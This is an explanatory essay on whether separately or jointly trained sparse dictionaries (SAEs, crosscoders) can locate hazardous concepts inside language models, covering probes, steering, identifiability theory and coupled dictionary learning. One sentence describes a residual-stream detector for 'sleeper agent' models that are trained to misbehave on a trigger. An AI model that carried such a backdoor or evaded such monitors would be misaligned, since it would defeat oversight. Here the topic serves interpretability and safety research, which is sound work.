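# Separately and jointly trained sparse dictionaries: what they can say about where a model represents hazardous concepts

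## What does it mean to say where a model represents a concept?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a neural network. One of its standard tools is the sparse dictionary, a large collection of directions. Any snapshot of the network's internal activity can be approximated by adding together a few of these directions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one recognisable concept, and they have used sparse dictionaries to look for hazardous concepts in language models. The term covers both dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow a pathogen or break into a computer system, and the model's representation of a request as harmful.

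Most researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer of the model. When they compare the layers, concepts seem to appear, vanish and split into finer ones with depth. Some of these changes happen in the model, but others may come from training the dictionaries separately. Crosscoders and some other methods train one dictionary on several layers at once. Whether the choice between separate and joint training matters for safety depends first on what it means to say where a model represents a concept.

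### Layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26. Every layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, and leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

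$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the state halfway through the layer, after attention has added its output. This running state is called the residual stream. Unrolling the equation shows that the state after layer 12 is the initial vector plus everything that layers 1 to 12 have added. Whatever layer 3 added is therefore still there at layer 12 unless some layer in between cancelled it, which is much of why it is hard to say where a model represents a concept.

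### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Inspecting the coordinates of such a vector one at a time is a poor way to find concepts, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. (A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, whether or not anybody has found it.) The features' directions then cannot all be at right angles to each other, so measuring along one direction also picks up part of the other features.

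*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are stored in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature equals 1 with a small probability $p$ and otherwise 0. When only one feature is on, the sign of $h$ identifies it. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then 0, as it is when both are off. This happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in ten thousand at $p = 0.01$. A purely linear readout, by contrast, explains at most half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Sparse features can therefore share a dimension with little error if the decoder is nonlinear. For large language models, superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that coordinates with several meanings can arise even where features do not outnumber neurons.

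A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}} h + b_{\mathrm{in}})$$

where $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a matrix and $b_{\mathrm{in}}$ a vector of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that, in the basic version, sets negative numbers to zero. The result $z$ is much longer than $h$, and most of its entries are zero. Each entry is the activation of one latent, the SAE's learned unit. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

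$$\hat h = W_{\mathrm{out}} z + b_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Each column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ is the decoder direction of one latent, the vector that the latent contributes when it is active, and $b_{\mathrm{out}}$ is a constant offset. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise, on average over a large body of text,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute activations, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity better, but the count's slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it. Designers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making the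 code any sparser. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations.

A separately trained sparse dictionary learns to reconstruct the activations of one layer using few active latents. Its loss has no term for concepts or for what the neighbouring layers' dictionaries contain, so a latent may or may not match a feature of the model.

*GPT and Prejudice* (2025) shows the usual workflow. The study trained eight SAEs, one for each layer of its model, with 2,688 latents at layers 1 and 2, 3,584 at layers 3 to 5, and 4,480 at layers 6 to 8, on the reasoning that deeper layers hold denser features. If layer 6 then shows finer concepts than layer 2, the difference in dictionary size is a possible reason. After training, a person or another language model labels a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly and writing a short description. If a latent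 in the dictionary for layer 12 of another model gets the label "dangerous pathogens", the natural summary is that the concept is in layer 12.

### Four meanings of "where"

That summary conflates at least four claims: that a probe can read the concept from the layer, that a dictionary trained on the layer has a latent for the concept, that changing the concept's representation there changes the model's behaviour, and that the layer is the first to compute the concept.

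A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations from one layer to predict whether a concept is present. A linear probe does this by computing the score $w^\top h + b$ from an activation $h$, with a learned direction $w$ and offset $b$. Probes are often so accurate at every layer that they don't help choose between layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) trained one that exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe that separated navigation puzzles from Boolean expressions scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B. The two tasks are worded differently, so a probe can distinguish them even at the earliest layers. High accuracy can also depend on a cue that occurs alongside the concept rather than on the concept itself. For this reason,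 *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot models, counts success on familiar data only as "weak decodability" and also tests whether the probe's output changes accordingly when the instruction in the prompt is swapped.

A probe may succeed at a layer whose dictionary has no latent for the concept. On a scale of six kinds of claim about a feature, Shi and colleagues distinguish accessibility, where some decoder recovers the feature's value, from identification, where a method recovers its actual direction. A feature can be accessible without being identified. The dictionary may be too small, or training may have divided the concept among several latents. A general latent may also fail to fire where a more specific one does, which is known as absorption. Dictionary results can also depend on a probe. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) trained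 its SAEs only at the layer where a probe performed best, so the probe had determined the location before any dictionary existed.

To find out whether the concept matters to behaviour at a layer, researchers intervene. Ablation deletes it from the state, for instance by removing the component along the probe's direction:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Steering instead adds a multiple of some direction to the model's activations. Its results often disagree with those of probes. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa could steer prompts whose right answer was London towards Paris at layer 22, but the same steering had no effect at layer 13, in the middle of the model, where practitioners usually steer. In Chameleon-7B, the causal effect peaked at layer 5, although the probe was perfect at every layer. A representation can also affect the output when probes read it poorly. *Causality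 ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found middle-layer tokens that influenced the count although probes read them poorly, as well as final-layer tokens that probes read well but that had no influence. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) documents cases in language models where steering works although a readout through the model's own output vocabulary finds nothing.

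A failed intervention is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept there. When *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a single layer, probes detected the shift at that layer but no longer detected it a few layers later. The paper attributes this to self-repair by the model. When it steered a range of layers, the effect reached the output.

The layer that first computes a concept is the hardest to establish, because the concept stays readable in the residual stream long afterwards. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) defines the "belief point" as the layer where the average probe score on positive examples rises most from the layer before. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, this is layer 22. But when the paper traced which latents drove the score, most of the signal came from two in the first layer, one for strong expletives and slurs and one for insults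 to a person's intelligence.

Their ablations also show that the result depends on what counts as "behaviour". At layer 22, deleting the latents that fed only the toxicity probe cut its mean score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the model's next token. Deleting the latents that fed only the next token changed that token every time and left the score at 101.8. The toxicity latents do have an effect inside the model, but a test that measures only one output token would not detect it.

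The four meanings can point to different layers, as a hypothetical five-layer model shows. The concept is "this text mentions a dangerous pathogen". After layer 1, the state holds separate directions for individual pathogen names, such as smallpox and Ebola. Layer 2 combines them into one general direction, which no later layer erases. Layer 4 reads that direction and writes a refusal signal, and the answer depends on that signal from then on. A researcher trains an SAE on the state after each layer. The dictionaries for layers 1 and 2 have a latent for each name, and those for layers 3 and 4 have one general latent. The dictionary for layer 5 has no general latent, so the general direction ends up in its reconstruction error.

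| State after layer | A probe reads the concept | The dictionary has a general latent | Deleting the general direction changes the answer | The layer first computes the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | yes | no | no | no |

The probe already works at layer 1 because it can add up the separate names itself. Deleting the general direction fails at layer 1 because that direction does not exist yet, and fails after layer 4 because the deletion comes too late.

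### Births, deaths and splits

Comparisons between layers use the terms birth, death and split, which all describe relations between dictionaries. A birth is a latent with no counterpart in the previous layer's dictionary, and a death is a latent with no counterpart in the next layer's. A split is one latent that corresponds to several narrower latents in another dictionary. In the invented model, the general latent is born at layer 3 and dies after layer 4, although the model computed the concept at layer 2 and kept it to the end. The birth could also be called a split, with the narrow latents in the earlier layer, if one latent is allowed several counterparts.

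How many latents seem to appear or disappear between layers therefore depends on what counts as a counterpart. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) took independently trained SAEs for the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents each, and measured how strongly the activations of latents in adjacent layers correlated over 10 million tokens. With a required correlation of 0.95, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and about 80% did in the later layers. A lower threshold can only reduce those figures. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) instead pairs the latents of two dictionaries one to one by the similarity of their weights. This gives every latent a partner, however poor the match, so a latent counts as new only if its match is worse than some chosen cutoff. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation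 and Steering in Language Models* (2025) concludes from that work that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers, which is nearly the opposite of what the correlation figures suggest.

Balcells and colleagues asked whether the vanished latents were gone from the model or the next SAE had failed to capture them. They searched the next SAE's reconstruction error along the old decoder directions, found no trace of them, and suggested that the features had split or merged. This check rules out only one kind of miss, in which a feature is left in the error. The error would also show no trace if the next SAE had divided an unchanged feature among several latents.

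### What safety work does with a location

Safety researchers use location claims to choose which layer to monitor, edit, or search for dangerous knowledge, and each use needs a different meaning of "where". Monitoring only requires that the concept can be read from the layer. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The detector projects the residual stream onto a single direction and separates triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly (an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance). It does this without any account of how the model uses that direction.

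Choosing where to edit a model requires the right kind of causal claim. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in the model GPT-J. Causal tracing corrupts the prompt, then restores the original activations at a few layers to see where the right answer comes back. They then overwrote the same facts at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits worked well at almost every layer they tried, including layers where tracing had found little. Restoring activations and overwriting a fact are both interventions, but they can identify different layers.

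A dictionary's quirks are most likely to mislead when it is used to search for dangerous knowledge, because the important finding may be that a concept is absent. An auditor who relied on the SAE for layer 5 of the invented model would report no general latent for dangerous pathogens, even though a probe on the same activations would easily find the concept.

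## When does a sparse dictionary recover the true features?

If a dictionary has no latent for dangerous pathogens, either the model lacks the feature or the training failed to find it. Researchers in signal processing have studied the second possibility for decades, under the name dictionary learning. Put many activation vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, and look for two matrices such that

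$$X \approx DZ$$

Each column of $D$ is a direction. Each column of $Z$ is the code of one activation vector and has at most $k$ nonzero entries. In an SAE, $D$ is the decoder matrix and the codes are the latents' activations. Suppose that $X$ arose this way from a true dictionary $D^*$ with $m$ directions. Then $D^*$ is identifiable if every dictionary that fits the data as well as $D^*$ does is $D^*$ itself.

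### Order and scale

Strictly speaking, it never has to be $D^*$. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the latents and $S$ a diagonal matrix that rescales them. Then

$$DZ = (D S^{-1} P^\top)(P S Z)$$

Reordering or rescaling a dictionary's directions, and adjusting the codes to match, gives a new pair that fits the data equally well and has just as many zeros in its codes. Identifiability can therefore only mean recovery up to order and scale, including sign. SAEs conventionally use unit-length directions, which fix the scale, and non-negative activations, which fix the sign, but the order remains arbitrary.

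Latent 500 in the dictionary for layer 6 therefore has no built-in relation to latent 500 in the dictionary for layer 7. Its number is arbitrary and depends on the random starting point. Even if both dictionaries were perfect, a researcher would have to match their latents before saying that any persisted, died or split.

Without sparsity, many more dictionaries would fit the data, because replacing the dictionary $D$ with $DR^{-1}$ and the codes $Z$ with $RZ$ leaves their product unchanged for any invertible matrix $R$. Most choices of $R$ make the codes dense, so the limit of $k$ active latents rules them out. Identifiability theorems give conditions under which this limit rules out every alternative to the true dictionary except reordered and rescaled versions of it.

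### Conditions for a unique dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011) prove a very general theorem in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They assume that two different codes with at most $k$ active entries never produce the same vector. This "spark condition" holds exactly when any $2k$ directions are linearly independent. Wide angles between the directions aren't enough to guarantee it. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, spread as far apart as possible. These directions sum to zero, so an input with all three features on looks exactly like an input with all three off.

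The proof is short for $k = 1$. Suppose the data contain each feature once, on its own, and some other dictionary with $m$ directions also explains each sample with one latent. Every true direction is then a multiple of a direction in the other dictionary. Two true directions cannot be multiples of the same one, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. So the other dictionary is the true one, reordered and rescaled.

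For larger $k$, the proof needs samples from every possible combination of $k$ features. Drawing $k+1$ random samples from each combination is enough, which makes

$$N = (k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

samples in all. Any algorithm that reconstructs these samples exactly, with at most $k$ active latents each, has then found the true dictionary. But the sample count is absurd at the scale of an SAE. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active at a time, on the small language model Pythia-160M. For those values the formula gives about $10^{98}$ samples, and they used 512 million. The formula gives a sufficient number, so far fewer samples might do, but the theorem then offers no assurance.

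The number of samples needed is much smaller if the dictionary has no more directions than the data have dimensions. (A dictionary with equally many is called complete.) For this case, Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, proved uniqueness with on the order of $m^3/(m-k)^2$ samples, provided the samples are well spread. If a fixed share of each code is zero, this number is proportional to $m$.

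Their smallest example shows why the spread matters. It has three directions, two of them active in each sample. If we ignore overall scale, the directions are the corners of a triangle, and every sample lies on a line through two corners. Nine samples, three on each line, can fit two different triangles, a case that also refuted a published theorem. If the lines hold four, three and two samples instead, only one triangle fits. Any other line crosses the line with four samples at one point at most, so three other lines could cover at most three of its samples. Every valid triangle must therefore include that line. The same argument fixes the line with three samples, and the last two samples fix the third line.

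These theorems assume that somebody has found exact codes with at most $k$ active entries. Much SAE training instead penalises the sum of absolute activations, the L1 penalty, and the true dictionary need not minimise that sum. Wu and Yu (2018), in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*, worked out when it is at least a local minimum, meaning that no small change to the directions lowers the sum. The answer depends on coherence, the largest overlap $\mu$ between two different directions. It is 0 if all directions are at right angles and 1 if two of them coincide. For a complete dictionary in which every pair overlaps by $\mu$, and codes with $k$ randomly chosen active entries of normally distributed strength, the condition is

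$$\sqrt{k}\,\mu < 1 - \frac{k-1}{m-1}$$

With 1,000 directions, an overlap of 0.1 allows up to 84 active features, and an overlap of 0.3 allows only 10. The number of samples needed grows as $m \log m$. This is far fewer than $10^{98}$ samples, but the guarantee is much weaker, because training that starts far from the true dictionary may end up in a different minimum.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that SAEs recover the true features when those features are extremely sparse. It also finds that when features are denser, some shrink in the reconstruction and others vanish from it.

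### Sources of error

A dictionary can be wrong because the true dictionary is not the optimum of the training objective. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, constructed a case with two features whose directions are at right angles. Each feature is active in 67% of samples. When both are active, they have nearly the same strength $a$, though not always the same sign, so these samples lie close to the diagonals. Coding such a sample takes a total activation of $2a$ with the true directions, but only about $\sqrt{2}\,a$ with a dictionary made of the two diagonals. The diagonals require more activation when only one feature is active, but their average over all samples is still lower, at about 10.6 compared with 10.7 for the true directions.

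Features that are on two thirds of the time are hardly sparse, but two rare features that usually co-occur would cause the same trouble, because the comparison depends on how often the features occur together rather than alone. Wang and colleagues also proved that if the true dictionary is a "sharp" minimum, where the loss rises in proportion to the distance in every direction, then it is the only sharp one. A researcher could in principle test for sharpness. The proof covers only complete dictionaries and data without noise.

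Even when the true dictionary is an optimum of the loss, several others may be equally good or nearly so. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed that SAEs and crosscoders can reach almost zero reconstruction error without recovering any true features. The encoder's directions are wrong, and the decoder compensates for them. The loss they analyze contains only the reconstruction error, and the activation function enforces sparsity, so the result applies better to SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations than to SAEs with an L1 penalty.

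Training can also miss the optimum. In a two-feature example by Tang and colleagues, one latent fires for both features, with its decoder direction halfway between them, and the other latent never fires. Adjusting the encoder or the decoder alone doesn't help, so training can stay there even though a perfect solution exists. Something similar seems to happen at scale. When Tang and colleagues trained an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting its dead latents partway through lowered the final loss.

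An SAE's encoder may also compute the wrong code even when the dictionary is right. The encoder scores each latent by projecting the activation vector onto one fixed direction, and under superposition that score also picks up part of other features. A threshold can remove this interference, but it also removes real but weak activations. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that such a one-pass encoder cannot produce the best code for every sparse input, even where a slower algorithm could. This worst-case result is compatible with accurate codes on a particular distribution of inputs, which *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* proves for extreme sparsity.

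Nelson and colleagues measured how much this matters in synthetic data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions. They trained the same SAE, which allowed negative activations, from different starting points. The dictionaries were very similar, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.935, but the sets of latents active on the same input overlapped by only 0.487, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one direction at a time and recalculates what remains to be explained, the overlap rose to 0.914. An SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions and an encoder that took five steps instead of one reached 0.997.

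On activations from Pythia-160M, the pattern reversed. Matching pursuit gave less consistent results across retraining than the ordinary encoders did. The five-step encoder reduced the reconstruction error but made the retrained SAEs less alike, so a better encoder is not enough by itself. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation.

The errors differ in what a researcher would see after retraining a dictionary from another random start:

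| Source of error | Likely result of retraining | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The true dictionary is not the optimum | The same wrong dictionary | A different objective |
| Several optima are nearly equal | A different dictionary with about the same loss | More varied data or extra constraints |
| Training misses the optimum | A different dictionary, often with a different loss | Better optimisation |
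| The encoder computes the wrong code | Possibly the same directions, but unreliable activations | A slower algorithm for the codes |

In practice the errors mix, partly because the encoder and decoder train together and a poor code can distort the learned directions. Tang and colleagues built a benchmark from 1,000 linear, sparse features in 768 dimensions, with each feature absent from 99% of samples. An SAE that keeps the $k$ largest activations recovered 84.9% of the features, a crosscoder recovered 56.4%, and a basic SAE with an L1 penalty recovered none. However, they compared the true directions with the encoder's weights, so a low score doesn't prove the decoder missed the features.

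### Do language models meet the conditions?

The theorems for complete dictionaries, from Wu and Yu, Wang and colleagues, and Cohen and Gillis, are the easiest to rule out. They would apply only if there were no superposition, which SAEs are meant to undo.

Some theorems allow extra directions, but those based on coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two directions, apply only when at most about $1/\mu$ features are active. In any arrangement of 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair overlaps by at least 0.033. This caps the number of active features, $k$, at roughly 30, below the 40 that Nelson and colleagues used. Real features probably overlap more than this minimum. Barez and colleagues judge that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because their features are correlated.

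A weaker requirement, the restricted isometry property, permits more active features. It requires the dictionary to roughly preserve the length of every sparse code:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2$$

Random directions satisfy this with high probability if there are enough dimensions. Nobody can check it for a learned dictionary, because there are too many combinations to test.

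Recovery also depends on which features occur together in text. Hillar and Sommer's result requires every combination of $k$ features to occur, and Wu and Yu choose the active features at random. But a text that mentions smallpox always mentions a pathogen, so "smallpox without pathogen" never appears in the data, however large the dataset. Such a hierarchy can also change which dictionary is optimal. If the two features have orthogonal directions and are both active with strength 1, coding them separately gives an L1 penalty of 2, while coding them with one latent in the direction of their sum gives about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower when the smallpox latent includes the pathogen direction and the general pathogen latent is inactive on texts about smallpox. This effect, called absorption, arises here because training successfully minimises its objective.

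Features with several dimensions raise a more basic difficulty. Suppose a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle. No pair of directions in the circle's plane is more correct than any other, so there is no unique pair to recover up to order and scale. An SAE can still approximate the circle with short, flat patches, but the boundaries between them may depend on the dictionary's size and the data.

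The theorem of Nelson and colleagues applies most closely to real SAEs. It requires restricted isometry only for combinations of latents that occur in the data, which makes the condition practical to estimate. If two SAEs also have low reconstruction error and sufficiently varied codes, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree. Part of the variety condition is that for every latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. A dictionary with faithful latents for "smallpox" and "pathogen" fails this, since any two inputs that share the first also share the second. A dictionary with absorption can pass, because its pathogen latent stays off when the smallpox latent is on. So the theorem can guarantee that two SAEs agree while both misrepresent the hierarchy. Nelson and colleagues explicitly don't claim to recover the true features.

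These conditions are sufficient, but SAEs might still recover a language model's true features without them. Nobody can tell from the theory whether they do. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers can rarely verify such assumptions, and that most guarantees break down under even mild violations. They show that some structure, such as which hidden variables two groups of observations share, remains identifiable under much weaker assumptions. But they assume that the map from hidden variables to observations is invertible, which excludes superposition.

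Good reconstruction also doesn't show that a dictionary has recovered the true features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) compared SAE latents with a list of known concepts, each a word in a particular grammatical role. SAEs that keep the $k$ largest activations reconstructed the representations well, but they matched the concepts less closely than SAEs trained with concept labels. Some of that gap is expected, because the researchers chose the list and the model's own features may differ from it.

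One proposed remedy is to train the model to meet the conditions for recovery. Barez and colleagues describe work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while pushing the decoder directions towards right angles with one another. This lowers their coherence, which makes the features easier to identify. But fine-tuning changes the model, so the resulting dictionary may not show where the original model represented a hazardous concept.

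## What does learning several dictionaries together add?

Signal-processing researchers often have two recordings of the same thing, such as a blurred and a sharp photograph, or a photograph and an X-ray of one painting. A language model's activations at two layers for the same token form a similar pair. Put the first signals side by side as the columns of a matrix $X_1$, and their partners, in the same order, in $X_2$. Independent training then solves two separate problems:

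$$\min_{D_1,\,Z_1} \lVert X_1 - D_1 Z_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert Z_1 \rVert_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_{D_2,\,Z_2} \lVert X_2 - D_2 Z_2 \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert Z_2 \rVert_1$$

No term links the two. Methods for coupled dictionaries create a link by tying the codes $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ together.

Veshki and Vorobyov (2019), in *A Fast Dictionary Learning Method for Coupled Feature Space Learning*, learned pairs of dictionaries from 20,000 pairs of sharp and blurred image patches, each 8 by 8 pixels. Patterns at the same position in the two dictionaries visibly corresponded when they learned the dictionaries together, but not when they learned them separately from the same patches. They judged this by eye and describe no attempt to match patterns across the separate dictionaries. Since the order of patterns in a dictionary is arbitrary, some patterns in the separate dictionaries may have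 had counterparts at other positions.

### Identical codes

The tightest coupling gives both signals the same code. Yang, Wright and colleagues (2010), in *Image Super-Resolution via Sparse Representation*, used it to estimate a sharp image from a low-resolution one. Let $X_1$ hold low-resolution patches and $X_2$ the matching high-resolution patches. To enlarge a new image, the method finds the sparse code of each low-resolution patch in $D_1$ and multiplies that code by $D_2$. Yang's master's thesis of the same title (2010) gives the training objective as

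$$\min_{D_1,\,D_2,\,Z} \frac{1}{n_1}\lVert X_1 - D_1 Z \rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{n_2}\lVert X_2 - D_2 Z \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)\lVert Z \rVert_1$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of entries in each kind of signal. Dividing by them stops the longer signal from dominating the loss. There is only one $Z$, so the two error terms combine into one if we stack the signals and the dictionaries:

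$$X = \begin{bmatrix} X_1/\sqrt{n_1} \\ X_2/\sqrt{n_2} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{bmatrix} D_1/\sqrt{n_1} \\ D_2/\sqrt{n_2} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \min_{D,\,Z} \lVert X - DZ \rVert_2^2 + \hat\lambda \lVert Z \rVert_1$$

Learning a dictionary for the stacked signals is ordinary dictionary learning on longer vectors, and any algorithm that trains a single dictionary can do it. A crosscoder is a stacked dictionary of this kind, with one block for each layer. The order of the latents is still arbitrary, but the whole stack shares it, so latent 500 is the same latent in both signals and a researcher doesn't have to match latents between them.

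### Wider angles between directions

Stacking can also make similar features easier to tell apart. Take two latents whose directions at layer $\ell$ are $a_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, all of length 1, and stack them over $L$ layers into $a$ and $b$. Each stacked vector has length $\sqrt{L}$, so

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell^\top b_\ell}{\sqrt{L}\,\sqrt{L}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \cos(a_\ell, b_\ell)$$

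The cosine of the stacked directions is the mean of the cosines at each layer. If two features have a cosine of 0.95 at one layer and 0.10 at another, their stacked directions have a cosine of 0.525. The angle between them is then 58 degrees, compared with 18 degrees at the layer where they nearly coincide.

The cosine between two features' directions affects whether a dictionary merges them. If a single latent lies halfway between two directions with cosine $c$, it leaves a share $(1-c)/2$ of the squared length unexplained whenever only one of the features is active. At the layer with cosine 0.95, that share is 2.5%, so an independently trained dictionary loses little by using one latent for both. In the stack, the share is almost 24%, so a dictionary trained on the stack loses much more by merging them.

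However, a mean is never lower than its lowest term, so the layer with cosine 0.10 separates this pair better by itself than the stack does. Stacking helps most when different pairs overlap strongly at different layers. The largest overlap in the stack can't exceed the average of the layers' largest overlaps, but it can exceed the largest overlap at the best layer. The formula also assumes that the directions have the same length at every layer. If they are longer at some layers, those layers get more weight in the average.

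Learning several dictionaries together makes the conditions of the previous section's coherence-based theorems a little easier to satisfy. For 4,096 directions, stacking two layers of 768 dimensions each lowers the smallest possible coherence from 0.033 to 0.020, which raises the limit on active features from about 30 to about 50.

Joint training doesn't help if the second signal repeats the first. Two features that keep a cosine of 0.95 at every layer also have a cosine of 0.95 when the layers are stacked. This can happen because the residual stream carries a lot of information forward unchanged. Yang noticed a related problem in images. If the low-resolution dictionary is a linear transform of the high-resolution one, joint training depends on the high-resolution patches alone. He therefore described the low-resolution patches by brightness gradients that also reflect the neighbouring pixels.

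### Uniqueness through coupling

Coupling can even determine components that no single dataset determines. The clearest results concern tensors, which here are tables of numbers with three indices instead of two. Sørensen and De Lathauwer (2015), in *Coupled Canonical Polyadic Decompositions*, studied several such tables that share one set of components:

$$x^{(n)}_{ijk} = \sum_{r=1}^{R} a^{(n)}_{ir}\, b^{(n)}_{jr}\, c_{kr}$$

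Table $n$ has its own vectors $a^{(n)}_r$ and $b^{(n)}_r$, but all tables share the vectors $c_r$. Taking this coupling into account provably gives weaker conditions for uniqueness, again up to order and scale. The joint decomposition can be unique even when none of the tables has a unique decomposition alone.

For example, suppose there are three components, and the vectors $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ are linearly independent, as are the three vectors $a_r$ in each table. In the first table, $b_1$ and $b_2$ are parallel and $b_3$ points elsewhere, so the table determines the line along $c_3$ but only the plane that contains $c_1$ and $c_2$. In the second table, $b_2$ and $b_3$ are parallel and $b_1$ points elsewhere, so the table determines the line along $c_1$ but only the plane that contains $c_2$ and $c_3$. The two planes intersect in the line along $c_2$, so the tables together determine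 all three components, although each alone leaves two ambiguous.

These theorems don't carry over directly to sparse dictionaries. Their proofs of uniqueness rely on the third index and on linear independence, and don't assume sparsity. The activations of one layer form a table with only two indices, token and dimension. But the theorems do show that features that can't be identified from any layer separately may still be identifiable from the layers together.

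### Looser couplings

A feature may be weak in one signal and strong in the other, which identical codes cannot express except through the lengths of the directions. He, Qi and Zaretzki (2013), in *Beta Process Joint Dictionary Learning for Coupled Feature Spaces*, therefore share only the choice of active latents. For each pair of signals they write the two codes as

$$z_1 = u \circ s_1, \qquad z_2 = u \circ s_2$$

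where $u$ is a list of zeros and ones that says which latents are active, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are separate lists of strengths, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. A latent still has the same meaning in both signals, but its strength can vary freely between them.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Semi-Coupled Dictionary Learning with Applications to Image Super-Resolution and Photo-Sketch Synthesis*, loosened the tie further. One of their tasks was to turn a photograph of a face into a sketch, and they considered equal codes too strong an assumption for images in such different styles. They learn two codes and a matrix $W$ that predicts one from the other:

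$$\min\; \lVert X_1 - D_1 Z_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lVert X_2 - D_2 Z_2 \rVert_2^2 + \gamma \lVert Z_2 - W Z_1 \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert Z_1 \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert Z_2 \rVert_1 + \lambda_W \lVert W \rVert_2^2$$

The minimum is over both dictionaries, both codes and $W$, and no direction may be longer than 1. The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the coupling. At $\gamma = 0$ the dictionaries are independent. If $W$ is fixed as the identity matrix and $\gamma$ is very large, the codes become identical. Training updates the codes, the dictionaries and $W$ in turn, holding the rest fixed each time.

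If the method were applied to two layers of a language model, column $j$ of $W$ would show which second-layer latents are predicted by latent $j$ at the first layer. One large entry would suggest that the latent persists, and several would suggest that it splits. But the penalty on $W$ is a sum of squares, which favours many small entries over a few large ones, so the columns would probably be harder to read than this. He and colleagues also object that the method doesn't enforce a correspondence between the two dictionaries while it learns them. A flexible $W$ can relate two dictionaries whose latents don't match one to one.

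### Shared and private parts

Another way to relax the coupling is to let each signal contain something that the other lacks. Deligiannis, Mota and colleagues (2016), in *X-Ray Image Separation via Coupled Dictionary Learning*, worked on the Ghent Altarpiece, which has panels painted on both sides. An X-ray of such a panel shows both paintings on top of each other, and the team wanted to separate them using ordinary photographs of each side.

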